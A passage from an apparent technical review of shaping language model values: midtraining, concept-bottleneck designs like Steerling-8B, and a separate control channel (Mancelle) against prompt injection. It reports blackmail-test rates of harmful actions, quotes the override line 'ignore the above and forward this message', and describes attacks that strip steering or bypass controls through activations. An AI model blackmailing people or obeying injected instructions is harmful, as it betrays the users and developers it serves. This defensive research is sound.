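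This helps developers who need to correct a midtrained value, but it also means that careless fine-tuning may undo a value they want to keep. Such a change can also be hard to detect from what a model says about its own values. The charter model that had switched to pursuing profit could still recite the charter, and its stated preference was still for following rules over making money. Developers therefore have to check a correction by watching what the model does.

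Midtraining does make a model somewhat more resistant to fine-tuning that contradicts the spec. When Baines and colleagues repeated the blackmail test on Qwen2.5-32B, they replaced 2 per cent of the fine-tuning examples with ones that contradicted the spec. Harmful actions rose from 6 to 31 per cent with midtraining and from 44 to 65 per cent without it. When 20 per cent of the examples contradicted the spec, the midtrained model reached 67 per cent, as high as before any of this training. If the spec had been wrong, the developer would have needed more examples to correct the midtrained model than one without midtraining, but not an impractical number.

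The correction method may matter too. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to have political leanings of different strengths, then tried to remove them. More fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture of opinions restored balance every time. Direct preference optimisation on an even mixture left the model's leanings almost unchanged, and some training sequences that included reinforcement learning didn't restore balance with any mixture. These leanings came from post-training, so leanings from pretraining could be harder to remove.

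No study has yet directly tested whether later training can change values that a model learned from the start. Minder and colleagues did not try to train their early models towards a different constitution. Tice and colleagues included bad stories from the start, and post-training overcame their effect, but the stories had raised misaligned choices by only six percentage points, so there was little to reverse.

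A developer could run the missing test of whether values learned earlier are harder to change by using two constitutions that disagree on something harmless, such as whether tact matters more than bluntness. One model would learn the "tact" constitution from the start of pretraining, a second would learn it only in midtraining, and a third would learn the "bluntness" constitution from the start. The developer would then fine-tune the first two towards bluntness, using the same training settings because these also affect how easily a model changes, and count the examples each needs to match the third on new dilemmas. Further training on unrelated data would show whether the preference for tact returns. If the first model needs far more examples than the second, the developer should include from the start only values it is unlikely to revise. The rest can wait until midtraining, which the developer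 can repeat from a saved copy of the model.

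## Routing predictions through named concepts

Besides changing the text a model trains on, as in the choices so far, a developer can change the network itself so that every prediction depends partly on named concepts, such as "contract law" or "sarcasm". People could then see which concepts contributed to the model favouring a word, and could reduce a concept's influence to change the prediction.

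### Why a list of concepts is not enough

The simplest design is the concept bottleneck model, which dates from 2020. One part of the network estimates how strongly each concept on a fixed list is present in the input, and another part makes the prediction from those estimates alone. Training therefore needs labels for the concepts as well as for the final answer. A network that identifies birds might first estimate whether the bird has a red breast and a hooked beak, then name the species. An expert who can see that the beak isn't hooked can correct that estimate and get a new prediction.

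A fixed list of concepts loses information. If two species share every feature on it, the network can't tell them apart. Training can also encode missing information in the concept estimates, which researchers call leakage. Each estimate is a number between 0 and 1, so the network might learn to give red-breasted birds 0.92 in woodland and 0.97 near water. The second part of the network can then use the habitat, although the estimate is still labeled "red breast".

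*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reviews several attempts to recover the lost information. Hybrid designs add an unlabeled side channel, and one of them, CB-LLM, also trains that channel to contain nothing about the named concepts. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number. All of these designs give the network more room for information that no label describes. Language models can hardly do without it, because the next word also depends on grammar, spelling and much else that a list of topics leaves out.

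### Building a list of 33,000 concepts

Steerling-8B applies the hybrid design to a language model with about 8 billion parameters. Almost everything known about it comes from Madsen and colleagues and their employer, Guide Labs. The company has a commercial interest in the results because it has a product that runs on the model, announced in *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026).

No existing list of concepts was broad enough for a pretraining corpus, so the company built one with a pipeline called Atlas. Software first split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. A language model gave each passage 10 to 15 tags for things like topic, purpose and tone. This produced 14 million different tags, many of them near-duplicates such as "missing dog" and "missing pet". Software then grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters. The researchers discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters,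 had a language model name the rest, and merged those with similar meanings.

The final list has 33,732 entries. Nearly all describe content, and 38 per cent fall under science. The researchers added short lists of tones and demographic references, and just eight categories relevant to alignment. The list is therefore much better suited to identifying a text's topic than to detecting deception or a wish to avoid shutdown.

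The researchers trained a smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to label the whole corpus. Running it adds a little over 2 per cent to the training compute, by the rough formula given earlier for labelling. A language model graded how relevant the smaller model's labels were to new passages, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.94, where 3 means the concept is moderately present, so Steerling-8B learned from fairly loose labels.

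Language models can give a convincing name to a meaningless cluster, so the researchers also tested the concepts on people. They showed nine people the words that were unusually common in passages with each of 100 concepts. The participants judged that the words formed a recognisable concept 55 per cent of the time, and called them incoherent or noisy 17 per cent of the time. For 34 of the concepts, eight people then rated possible names without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants and 2.72 or less for names of similar but wrong concepts.

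This is good evidence that the names usually fit the text they came from. But the test covered about 0.1% of the list, and it tested the labels, not the trained model, so a variable in Steerling-8B could have a sensible name and still represent something else.

### Splitting a score into parts

In an ordinary language model, the last layer produces a list of activations, *h*. Each word *y* in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, *W*ᵧ, and the word's score is *h*·*W*ᵧ. Steerling-8B splits *h* into three parts before computing the scores:

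*h* = Σ *a*ᵢ*K*ᵢ + Σ *b*ⱼ*U*ⱼ + *ε*.

Each *K*ᵢ is the direction for a named concept, and *a*ᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the model detects it. Each *U*ⱼ is the direction for one of 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model works out for itself, with strength *b*ⱼ. The residual, *ε*, is whatever remains. Because the last step only multiplies and adds, the score splits in the same way:

score of *y* = Σ *a*ᵢ(*K*ᵢ·*W*ᵧ) + Σ *b*ⱼ(*U*ⱼ·*W*ᵧ) + *ε*·*W*ᵧ.

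Suppose the text so far is "The bank was", and only two words could come next. The numbers here are invented.

| Part | Strength | Contribution to "closed" | Contribution to "muddy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance (named) | 0.8 | +2.0 | −0.8 |
| Rivers (named) | 0.3 | −0.3 | +1.5 |
| Unnamed concepts | | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| Residual | | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Total score | | 3.0 | 1.2 |

These scores give "closed" a probability of 86 per cent. Setting the strength of "finance" to zero changes the scores to 1.0 and 2.0 and lowers the probability of "closed" to 27 per cent. Anyone with the table could predict this change before making the edit.

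The edit also raised the score of "muddy", because "finance" had been lowering it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this side effect can make irrelevant words more likely. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the concept of academic and commercial publishing, words such as "breakpoints" became more likely. Their suppression method therefore removes only the concept's positive contributions. In the example, "muddy" would stay at 1.2 and "closed" would end up at 45 per cent.

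The parts add up exactly because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so the sum would be exact even if every concept direction were random. The explanation is useful only if the residual is small and the concept names are accurate. An edit works only if the program keeps the residual at its old value, because recomputing it would restore what the edit removed.

Madsen and colleagues trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters without the residual. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, levelled off at around 31 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the version with a residual, so they kept the residual. Yet Guide Labs' model announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model made little difference on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible because Steerling-8B was trained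 with random parts of the residual missing and so learned to work without them, whereas the smaller model was trained with no residual at all.

### How much goes through the concepts

The researchers measure how much of a prediction the concepts account for by taking the absolute size of each part's contribution. After midtraining, named and unnamed concepts together made up 87.6 per cent of the total. This figure doesn't separate the named concepts from the unnamed ones. In the example above, concepts account for 87 per cent of the prediction of "closed", but named concepts account for only 57 per cent.

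Using absolute sizes can also be misleading when contributions cancel. For example, the named concepts might add 5 to a score, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the residual add 1. By this measure, the named and unnamed concepts together would account for 91 per cent of the score, even though their contributions cancel and the score equals the residual.

People can sometimes work out afterwards what an unnamed concept means. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes unnamed concepts for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. But naming concepts post hoc carries the usual risk that the name is wrong.

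### Training the concepts to match their names

The labels apply to whole passages, so the model has to learn which words express a concept. If *a*ₜ is the strength of a concept at word *t*, the model's estimate that the concept appears somewhere in the passage is

1 − Π(1 − *a*ₜ).

Strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three words give an estimate of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 78 per cent. A concept loss compares this estimate with the label. A second loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce whatever the correct named concepts leave out, and an independence loss penalises overlap between the two groups. All three are added to the usual loss for predicting text.

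To limit leakage, the researchers replaced the model's own estimates with the correct labels before it made its prediction, every time at first and about half the time later. When they phased out this replacement completely in a smaller model, general ability didn't suffer, but the concepts drifted away from their names. A language model rated how well the words each concept most strongly promoted matched its label. The average rating was about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the replacement continued. Training to predict text evidently changes what a named variable means unless something prevents it.

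A finished model has no correct labels to use, so midtraining phased out the replacement anyway. This time the rating held steady at 3.77, perhaps because the concepts had already stabilized.

### Tracing an output to the prompt and the training data

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in blanks instead of always predicting the next word. During training, a randomly chosen share of the tokens is blank. The model works on blocks of 64 tokens and can use everything in the current block and earlier ones.

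This helps when someone wants to know which words in a prompt influenced the output, because the model already knows a blank as a missing word. Madsen and colleagues measure a word's influence with integrated gradients, which changes the word into a blank in *S* small steps and adds up the effects:

influence = (1/*S*) Σ (*T*_word − *T*_blank) · *g*ₛ.

Here *T*_word and *T*_blank are the lists of numbers that represent the word and the blank, and *g*ₛ is how sensitive the output score is to small changes at step *s*. The model never trained on mixtures of a word and a blank, so only the two ends of this path resemble its training data. Replacing the word with the blank and measuring the change in the score would avoid these mixtures, but it takes a separate run for every word.

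Users can also search for training passages that resemble the model's output. A small network translates Steerling-8B's activations for a passage into the format used by the labelling model. The system compares the result with the labelling model's records of about 11 billion training passages, which take up 808 gigabytes, and returns the closest matches. In a test with 1,000 passages from the index, the search found the right one among its top ten results 96.8 per cent of the time. Those queries were already in the labelling model's format, so the test did not cover the translation.

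Madsen and colleagues say clearly that this search shows similarity, not cause. The company was less careful in its announcement, which described the results as the training data that drove the output. As with the document identifiers described earlier, a match does not prove influence, but the search is still a reasonable way to find documents worth checking.

### Does the cost grow with size?

Madsen and colleagues tested how the concepts affect performance by training ordinary next-word models and diffusion models, with and without concepts, at sizes from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters. For each compute budget *C*, they estimated the lowest loss each design could reach, then fitted a curve of the form *aC*^*α*. A more negative *α* means loss falls faster as compute grows. Adding concepts changed *α* from −0.060 to −0.070 for next-word models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion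 models.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that concepts impose a small, fixed offset rather than a penalty that grows with scale. Taken literally, the improvement with scale would mean that models with concepts eventually overtake ordinary ones, but they don't claim this. They point out that the fixed list of concepts burdens the smallest models most, which makes the improvement look steeper than it is.

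The evidence for this is thinner than the paper suggests. The compute budgets listed run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for ordinary models and from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ for models with concepts. Together they span less than the three orders of magnitude that Madsen and colleagues report, and the two groups overlap across only a tenfold range. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these budgets, and it has no matched baseline. The penalty didn't grow among small models, which is encouraging, but the results don't establish how large it is at 8 billion parameters.

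The small models predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well, at 2.61 compared with an actual 2.72. How much compute the 0.11 difference represents is hard to estimate because the calculation depends on the irreducible loss, and the researchers' 90 per cent interval for that runs from 0.14 to 2.47.

All four measures of interpretability improved with compute. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and at keeping named and unnamed ones separate, while more training text mainly helped the concepts match their names. Predictions based on the small models were close for two of the measures in Steerling-8B. Concepts were predicted to account for 91.5 per cent of its scores (the actual figure was 87.6), and the predicted rating for names was 3.87 (it was 3.77). Predictions of the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, where lower is better, were much less reliable. One method predicted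 2.16 and another 0.62, and the actual value was 1.55.

The model's concept-detection loss of 0.002 also needs careful interpretation. About eight of the 33,732 concepts apply to a typical passage, so a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would score about 0.0023. The announcement's figure of 96.2 per cent for the area under the curve is more useful. It means that, given one passage with a concept and one without, the model almost always rates the right one higher.

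### What the full model cost and how well it performs

Pretraining used 1.2 trillion tokens and took 320 GPUs about 21 days. Midtraining added 150 billion tokens. The concept layer holds about 4 per cent of the parameters at this size, and would hold less than 1 per cent in the largest models if the list of concepts stayed the same.

After midtraining, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks. That was about 10 per cent below the 57.8 averaged by six open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling-8B beat the two weakest, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but trailed the other four by 8 to 16 percentage points. After post-training the gap was wider. It averaged 33.6 per cent on six benchmarks, about 26 per cent below the 45.4 averaged by five similar models.

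It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the concepts, because the other models also used more compute, were trained on different data and generate text differently. The researchers also made some mistakes. They gradually increased the share of blanks during pretraining until most of the text was missing, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The corpus also contained too little mathematics and code. Midtraining fixed much of this, raising the MMLU score by 17 percentage points and the score on school mathematics by 30.

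### Steering with the built-in directions

Every concept already has a direction in the model, so the researchers don't have to estimate one from examples before steering. They push the output towards a concept by adding its direction to the activations in several layers. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* explains that they do this only at positions that are still blank, so the push fades as the model fills in the text.

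The edit in the "bank" example changed one term in the final sum, so its effect on the next word's score was known in advance. But pushing on earlier layers changes everything computed after them, so the formula can't predict the result.

The researchers tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model graded each text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and on how well written it was. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two average grades, which is low if either one is low.

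| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Prompt describing the concept, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after midtraining | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt did but made the writing much worse. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model never having been steered before, so they added four short phases to midtraining that trained it to respond to steering. In a direct comparison, these phases raised the combined score from 1.09 to 1.19 and left benchmark results almost unchanged.

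The finished model scored 1.15, about the same as simply prompting the earlier version. It had trained on much more text after the steering phases, so some of their effect may have worn off, though its training data was also different. Having a direction built in is evidently no guarantee that steering with it will work well. A developer who wants to steer a model should include steering in its training and test it again at the end. (Another approach, covered in the next section, gives steering an input of its own.)

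Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes using a model's named concepts to correct harmful outputs. If the model gives instructions for making explosives, for example, a developer finds the concepts that contributed most to that output and suppresses them. This is quicker than retraining, but the model may need the same concepts for harmless answers about mining or chemistry. To judge the method, a developer would need to know how often it stops harmful answers and how often it makes harmless ones worse.

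### What post-training did to the concepts

The researchers post-trained the model on example conversations that they labelled with concepts, and they kept the concept losses switched on. The table shows three measures after each stage. Overlap is the independence loss, so lower is better.

| Measure | Pretraining | Midtraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of score from all concepts | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
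| Match between concepts and names (out of 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Overlap of named and unnamed concepts | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |

Two of the measures improved slightly, but overlap nearly doubled and ended well above its level at the end of pretraining. If an unnamed concept carries some of the same information as "finance", turning "finance" off removes only part of its influence, and the table of contributions understates that influence. Overlap had also risen late in pretraining, which nobody had expected from the small experiments. Developers should therefore measure it after every stage.

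Post-training used only example conversations, so it is unknown how reinforcement learning would affect the concepts. If a company fine-tuned the model on unlabelled data, nothing would keep the concepts tied to their names.

### What the named concepts leave out

The concept layer sits after all 32 layers of the main network, which stay as opaque as before. If a model deliberately gave bad investment advice, the list of concept contributions might show "investment", "retirement" and a reassuring tone, exactly as it would for good advice.

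A GreaterWrong discussion post, *Steerling-8B*, which has the same title as the company's announcement, raises a related worry that training a model to produce the right concept labels might make it look interpretable without the concepts having any real effect on its decisions. The worry doesn't quite hold for the final step, where changing a concept does change the score. But it is a fair objection to treating the concepts as the model's reasons, because the earlier layers may determine the decision first and then activate concepts that fit it.

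The safeguards against leakage are also incomplete. The independence loss detects only linear overlap between the named concepts and the rest of the activations, so it can't detect a named concept that carries extra information, like the "red breast" variable that also recorded the habitat. A developer could look for this by training a probe to predict unrelated properties, such as the writer's gender, from the strengths of the named concepts. Another probe could check whether a named concept is still detectable in the unnamed concepts and the residual.

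### An outside test

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) appears to contain the only published outside test of concept edits in Steerling-8B. The researchers gave the model short descriptions of patients, some of whom needed urgent care. In the cases written by doctors, the model recognised 47 emergencies and missed 85. For each case, the researchers picked the 20 concepts whose strengths differed most between recognised and missed emergencies of that kind, and changed them.

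The best setting, which oddly switched the chosen concepts off, corrected 17 of the 85 misses but spoiled 25 of the 47 correct answers. Changing random concepts corrected 26 misses and spoiled 29 correct answers, so choosing the concepts carefully made no detectable difference.

This result is poor, but the test was hard for the model. The study came out in March 2026, and the version Guide Labs had released in February was a base model, not trained to follow instructions. Across all 400 cases, the model flagged 35 per cent of the emergencies and 30 per cent of the harmless cases, so it had little medical judgement for an edit to bring out. Basu and colleagues report removing random sampling from the answers for two of the other methods they tested but not for this one, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

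Their explanation is also doubtful. They concluded that the concepts contribute almost nothing to the output because 99.92 per cent of concept strengths were below 0.01. But the midtrained model is designed to use only its 32 strongest named concepts at a time, about 0.1 per cent of the list, so nearly all strengths should be close to zero. A more telling finding is that the strengths of the chosen concepts hardly differed between recognised and missed emergencies, which suggests that the list had no concept for what the model was getting wrong.

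Basu and colleagues also steered an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B, along a direction estimated from its own right and wrong answers. This corrected 19 of 79 misses and turned only 4 of 65 correct answers wrong. Qwen was better at the task to begin with, so the two models can't be compared directly, but the post-hoc method did produce a net improvement.

A fairer test would use the post-trained Steerling-8B on a task it already does reasonably well, with random sampling turned off. It would compare edits to chosen concepts with equally large edits to random ones, and include the best post-hoc method on a matched model without concepts. It should also check whether the whole answer changes as expected, since the formula guarantees only the effect on the next word's score.

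## A separate input for steering

Steering Steerling-8B means changing its internal activations, and large changes made its writing worse. A developer could instead give the model a second input that carries only control signals and train it from the start to write the kind of text those signals describe. Castillo and colleagues built two models this way, Mancelle-3B and Mancelle-400M.

### Why later text can override an instruction

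When a model summarises an email, it receives the developer's instruction and the email as one stream of text. If the email contains "ignore the above and forward this message", the model may obey. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data. Developers tag each part of the text to show where it came from, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who is speaking by how the text sounds, not by its tag.

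Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares this to an old weakness in the telephone network. The network carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so people could control it by whistling. Phone companies fixed the weakness in the 1980s by sending the control signals on a separate channel.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that language models need a similar change. Suppose someone looks at one of a model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with each equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

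½(1 − *TV*),

where *TV*, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. If *TV* is 0.9, even the best guesser is wrong 5 per cent of the time. In an ordinary model there is some overlap, since a word like "the" starts with the same list of numbers in an instruction and in an email. Pant and colleagues conclude that no amount of training can guarantee perfect protection.

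This argument is weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't establish how often attacks will succeed, and the overlap in the later layers is an assumption. It also doesn't apply to models that process trusted and untrusted input in separate networks with a restricted connection between them, which is close to what Castillo and colleagues built.

### Supplying the source

In the earlier Wikipedia and Reddit example, a few chatty sentences made "lol" nearly three times as likely, because the model had to infer the source from the text. If the developer supplies the source as a separate input, those sentences no longer affect which source the model assumes.

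They can still have some influence, because the prediction also depends on the text itself. In a natural corpus, a page labelled "Wikipedia" nearly always reads like Wikipedia, so training gives the model few examples of how to respond when the label and the text disagree. Anyone can also imitate a label that is part of the text, such as Korbak and colleagues' "good" marker.

### Adding separation to a finished model

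Some researchers have tried to separate instructions from data without repeating pretraining. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) changed the list of numbers that represents each word as it enters the network. For words in the data, they split the list into pairs and turned each pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*), so a word's list when it is data is at right angles to its list when it is an instruction. They then fine-tuned six models on ordinary instructions and answers, with no examples of attacks. The models' scores for obeying requests in the instructions while ignoring requests in the data rose by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points. On one set of prompt injections, the average success rate fell from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent. *Heads of Security* (2026) adapted the method to a reasoning model and found that it made the model worse at using tools.

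Li (2026), in *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers*, gave a finished 8-billion-parameter model extra layers that read only the developer's instructions. On a test of obeying those instructions over a long conversation, the modified model scored 58.6 per cent, above the 42.3 of a model with equally large ordinary layers added but below the 60.8 of the unmodified model. Attacks that fill the prompt with examples of bad behaviour succeeded 25 per cent of the time against the modified model and 10 per cent against the unmodified one. Untrusted text could still reach the rest of the network by the usual route, and Li kept the original parameters fixed, so they were never trained to rely on the new route.

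### Borrowing features from another model

Castillo and colleagues wanted the control input to cover many subjects, so that a developer wouldn't have to choose a few labels before pretraining and start again if they were wrong. They took the list of subjects from a sparse autoencoder trained on Google's Gemma 3 4B. *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (2025) had already trained a 386-million-parameter model to predict features from an older model's autoencoder, and made it write web addresses by strengthening the matching feature.

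The autoencoder had 65,536 features. Castillo and colleagues kept 16,261 that were neither too rare nor too common and that a language model rated consistent. They checked 150 features by hand and agreed with the model's ratings about 80 per cent of the time. They grouped features with similar descriptions, then chose the groups that best covered the corpus while keeping at most 100 active in any passage. This left 844 groups containing 7,208 features.

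The researchers cut the training documents into passages of 128 Gemma tokens, and counted a group as active in a passage if any of its features responded to any token. The signal for a passage marks some groups as present and some as absent, and leaves out the rest. For a passage about a disputed mortgage, the signal might mark "loans" and "court cases" as present and "cookery" as absent. They varied the number of marked groups at random, up to 48 present and 48 absent, so that the model wouldn't depend on receiving a fixed number.

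One network, the encoder, processes the signal. A second network, the decoder, reads the text and predicts the next token as usual, but each of its layers can also read the encoder's output. Nothing passes from the decoder back to the encoder, so the text can't change how the encoder represents a given signal.

During training, the signal comes from the passage the decoder is about to predict. When the finished model generates text, that passage doesn't exist yet, so the model predicts which groups will be active next and feeds its predictions to the encoder. A developer steers the model by replacing some or all of these predictions.

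### The two losses

The model therefore has to learn two tasks, and its training loss has two parts:

*L* = *L*_text + 0.1 × *L*_features.

The first is the usual loss for predicting text, except that the probability of each token now depends on the signals as well as the text so far. The second trains the model to predict the next passage's signal:

*L*_features = −(1/*K*) Σ [*b* log *q* + (1 − *b*) log(1 − *q*)].

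Here *b* is 1 if a group is active in the next passage and 0 if it isn't, *q* is the probability the model gave that the group would be active, and *K* is the number of such predictions, 844 for every passage after the first. If the model gives "loans" a probability of 0.8, that prediction adds 0.22 to the sum when loans come up and 1.61 when they don't. The factor of 0.1 keeps this task secondary to predicting text.

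The text loss teaches the decoder to use the signals, because they contain hints about the text it has to predict. Suppose the text so far makes law and cookery equally likely as the next subject. A signal that identifies the subject can reduce the total loss over the passage by log 2, about 0.69. But if the text already makes law 99 per cent likely, the average saving is only 0.056. In most documents the subject is obvious from the preceding text, so training would do little to teach the decoder to use the signal.

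The researchers therefore cut documents at 15 per cent of the boundaries between passages and shuffled the continuations, so an article on mortgages might suddenly turn into a recipe. At these points the decoder can predict what comes next only from the signal. The signal also marks as absent the groups that were most active in the original continuation, which trains the decoder to follow the signal when the preceding text suggests a different continuation.

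In a comparison of 400-million-parameter models, splicing made steering 12.2 per cent stronger at the highest setting, with no change in fluency and little difference in general ability. Splicing didn't noticeably improve resistance to attack, but Castillo and colleagues think these small models followed instructions too poorly for that test to be informative.

After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the models on conversations. In about 29 per cent of these, another language model had written the answers in terms of an unrelated concept, and the answers were accompanied by the matching signals.

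### How strong the steering is

A developer can compute a signal for a new concept from 144 example texts, half with the concept and half without, or from a one-sentence description. Castillo and colleagues tested both methods on 100 concepts held out from training, with ten questions per concept. A language model graded the replies from 0 to 2 on how strongly they expressed the concept, whether they addressed the question, and how fluent they were.

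They compared Mancelle-3B with Pythia-2.8B, an older open model with a similar amount of training, which they fine-tuned on the same conversations except the steered ones. They also tested two much stronger models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B. The table shows each method at the setting that expressed the concept most strongly.

| Model and method | Concept | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
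| Mancelle-3B, signal from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| Mancelle-3B, signal from a sentence | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Pythia, prompt | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia, steering vector | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Pythia, fine-tuned for each concept | 0.89 | 1.85 | 1.17 |
| Pythia, fine-tuned to follow steering prompts | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Qwen, prompt | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| SmolLM3, prompt | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.45 |

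Mancelle-3B clearly beat the steering vector, which expressed the concept only by turning Pythia's replies into nonsense. Its lead over prompting the two stronger models was small enough to be due to chance, and those models wrote better. The strongest steering, with a score of 1.61, came from an ordinary model, a version of Pythia fine-tuned on Mancelle's steered conversations with the concept written into the prompt. Strong steering evidently doesn't require a separate channel, so the case for one depends on how well it resists attack.

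Most of the control's effect also comes in the upper half of its range, which runs from 0 to 6. Mancelle-3B's concept score was 0.27 at 0, 0.37 at 3 and 1.31 at 6. A typical strongly steered reply explained the price of Kobe beef by comparing it to the balance on a high-interest loan. Relevance here means staying on the subject, so a relevant reply can still be incorrect, as this one was when it said that the beef usually comes from Argentina.

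### Steering under attack

Castillo and colleagues then added adversarial text to the questions to try to make each model drop the concept while still writing fluently. Some attackers saw only the model's replies. Stronger attackers could use the model's parameters to optimise inputs that needn't correspond to real words. The table shows how much of the original concept score remained under attack on 50 concepts.

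| Model and method | Attacker sees only replies | Attacker uses the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, signal from examples | 92% | 81% |
| Mancelle-3B, signal from a sentence | 88% | 81% |
| Qwen, prompt | 26% | 45% |
| SmolLM3, prompt | 19% | 34% |
| Pythia, fine-tuned to follow steering prompts | 85% | 33% |

Prompts in the two stronger models were easy to override. The fine-tuned Pythia resisted much better, and because it started higher, it finished the first attack with a concept score of 1.41, compared with 1.23 for Mancelle-3B. The separate channel held up better under stronger attacks. In the second column, Pythia's score fell to 0.56, while Mancelle-3B's stayed at 1.06. Another attacker, which also saw only the replies but trained on them, removed 21 of 47 successfully steered concepts from Pythia and 2 of 37 from Mancelle-3B.

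These tests all used Mancelle-3B's highest setting, at which the developer's signal completely replaces the model's own predictions. At lower settings, part of the signal still comes from the model's predictions based on the text, so an attacker might influence it. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge this risk but expect such an attack to require access to the parameters.

The attackers were also trying to remove a subject, such as rental services, not to make the model obey a command hidden in an email. A user's request still reaches Mancelle-3B as ordinary text, and groups of features for subjects and styles can't easily express "summarise this email". The channel may protect a standing setting the developer chose, but it doesn't separate the user's request from the document it refers to. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026), which proposes a different way to separate trusted from untrusted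 text, tests its design on three sets of injected instructions unlike those in its training data. Mancelle-3B would need a similar test before anyone relied on it against prompt injection.

### The matched comparison and the price

The best evidence about the design comes from the smaller model, Mancelle-400M, because Pythia had different pretraining data. The researchers trained Mancelle-400M and an ordinary model with 399 million parameters on the same documents, with nearly the same settings. Mancelle-400M scored 1.51 for concept and 0.85 for fluency. Prompting the ordinary model gave 0.76 and 0.89, and fine-tuning it for each concept gave 0.93 and 0.98. After the attacks on its input, Mancelle-400M still scored at least 1.25, while no method on the ordinary model scored above 0.83.

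This comparison left out the strongest competing method from the larger test. The ordinary model was trained on the steered conversations, but without any indication of which concept each answer was meant to express. Training another copy with the concept in the prompt would show how much of Mancelle-400M's advantage comes from the channel and how much from the conversations.

Mancelle-400M was also much less capable. It averaged 0.154 on six benchmarks, scaled so that guessing scores zero, while the ordinary model averaged 0.221. The gap was smaller at the larger size, where Mancelle-3B scored 0.317 and Pythia scored 0.338. Castillo and colleagues attribute the larger model's lower score to repeating its training data nearly ten times. That can't explain the result at 400 million parameters, because the ordinary model repeated its data too. An ordinary model with the same decoder and no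 encoder scored 0.213 with only 286 million parameters, so the encoder wasn't simply using up parameters that the decoder needed.

Some of the loss may come from the answer format. Mancelle-400M scored 20.8 per cent on MMLU, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and early versions of Mancelle-3B often failed to reply with a single letter when a question called for one. But its score on a programming test, which isn't multiple-choice, also fell from 10.4 to 1.2 per cent. A developer should therefore expect some real loss of ability, at least in small models.

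Labelling took 5 to 10 per cent of Mancelle-3B's compute budget because the researchers labelled each document once and trained on it many times. If they had used only fresh text, labelling would have needed about half as much compute as pretraining. The rough formula given earlier produces a similar figure, 44 per cent, for a 4-billion-parameter labeller and a 3-billion-parameter model. With the same labeller, a 100-billion-parameter model would need only about 1 per cent extra compute, although it might also need a more detailed list of features from a larger labeller.

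### Where the control fails

Someone who can change the model's activations can bypass the channel. Castillo and colleagues subtracted each concept's direction from the activations, stopping before fluency fell by more than a fifth. This lowered Mancelle-3B's concept score by up to 39 per cent when the signal came from examples. It lowered the score by 51 to 65 per cent in models steered with the simplest kind of vector, but by only 10 to 16 per cent in models steered by a prompt. In another test, writing directly into 14 of Mancelle-3B's layers cut its score from 1.33 to 0.38.

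As with a chip's scan chain, the developer therefore has to keep outsiders away from the internals, which is impossible after publishing the parameters.

Mancelle-3B's controls also come from another model. If Gemma's autoencoder missed a concept, or the language model that judged its features rejected it, no group represents that concept directly. Korznikov and colleagues' tests suggest that autoencoders are most likely to miss rare concepts, which may include the ones that matter most for safety. The developer can combine existing groups to represent a missing concept, and the tests on 100 concepts show that this often works for subjects such as electrical circuits or mortgages. Adding a new group would require relabelling the corpus and repeating at least part of the training.

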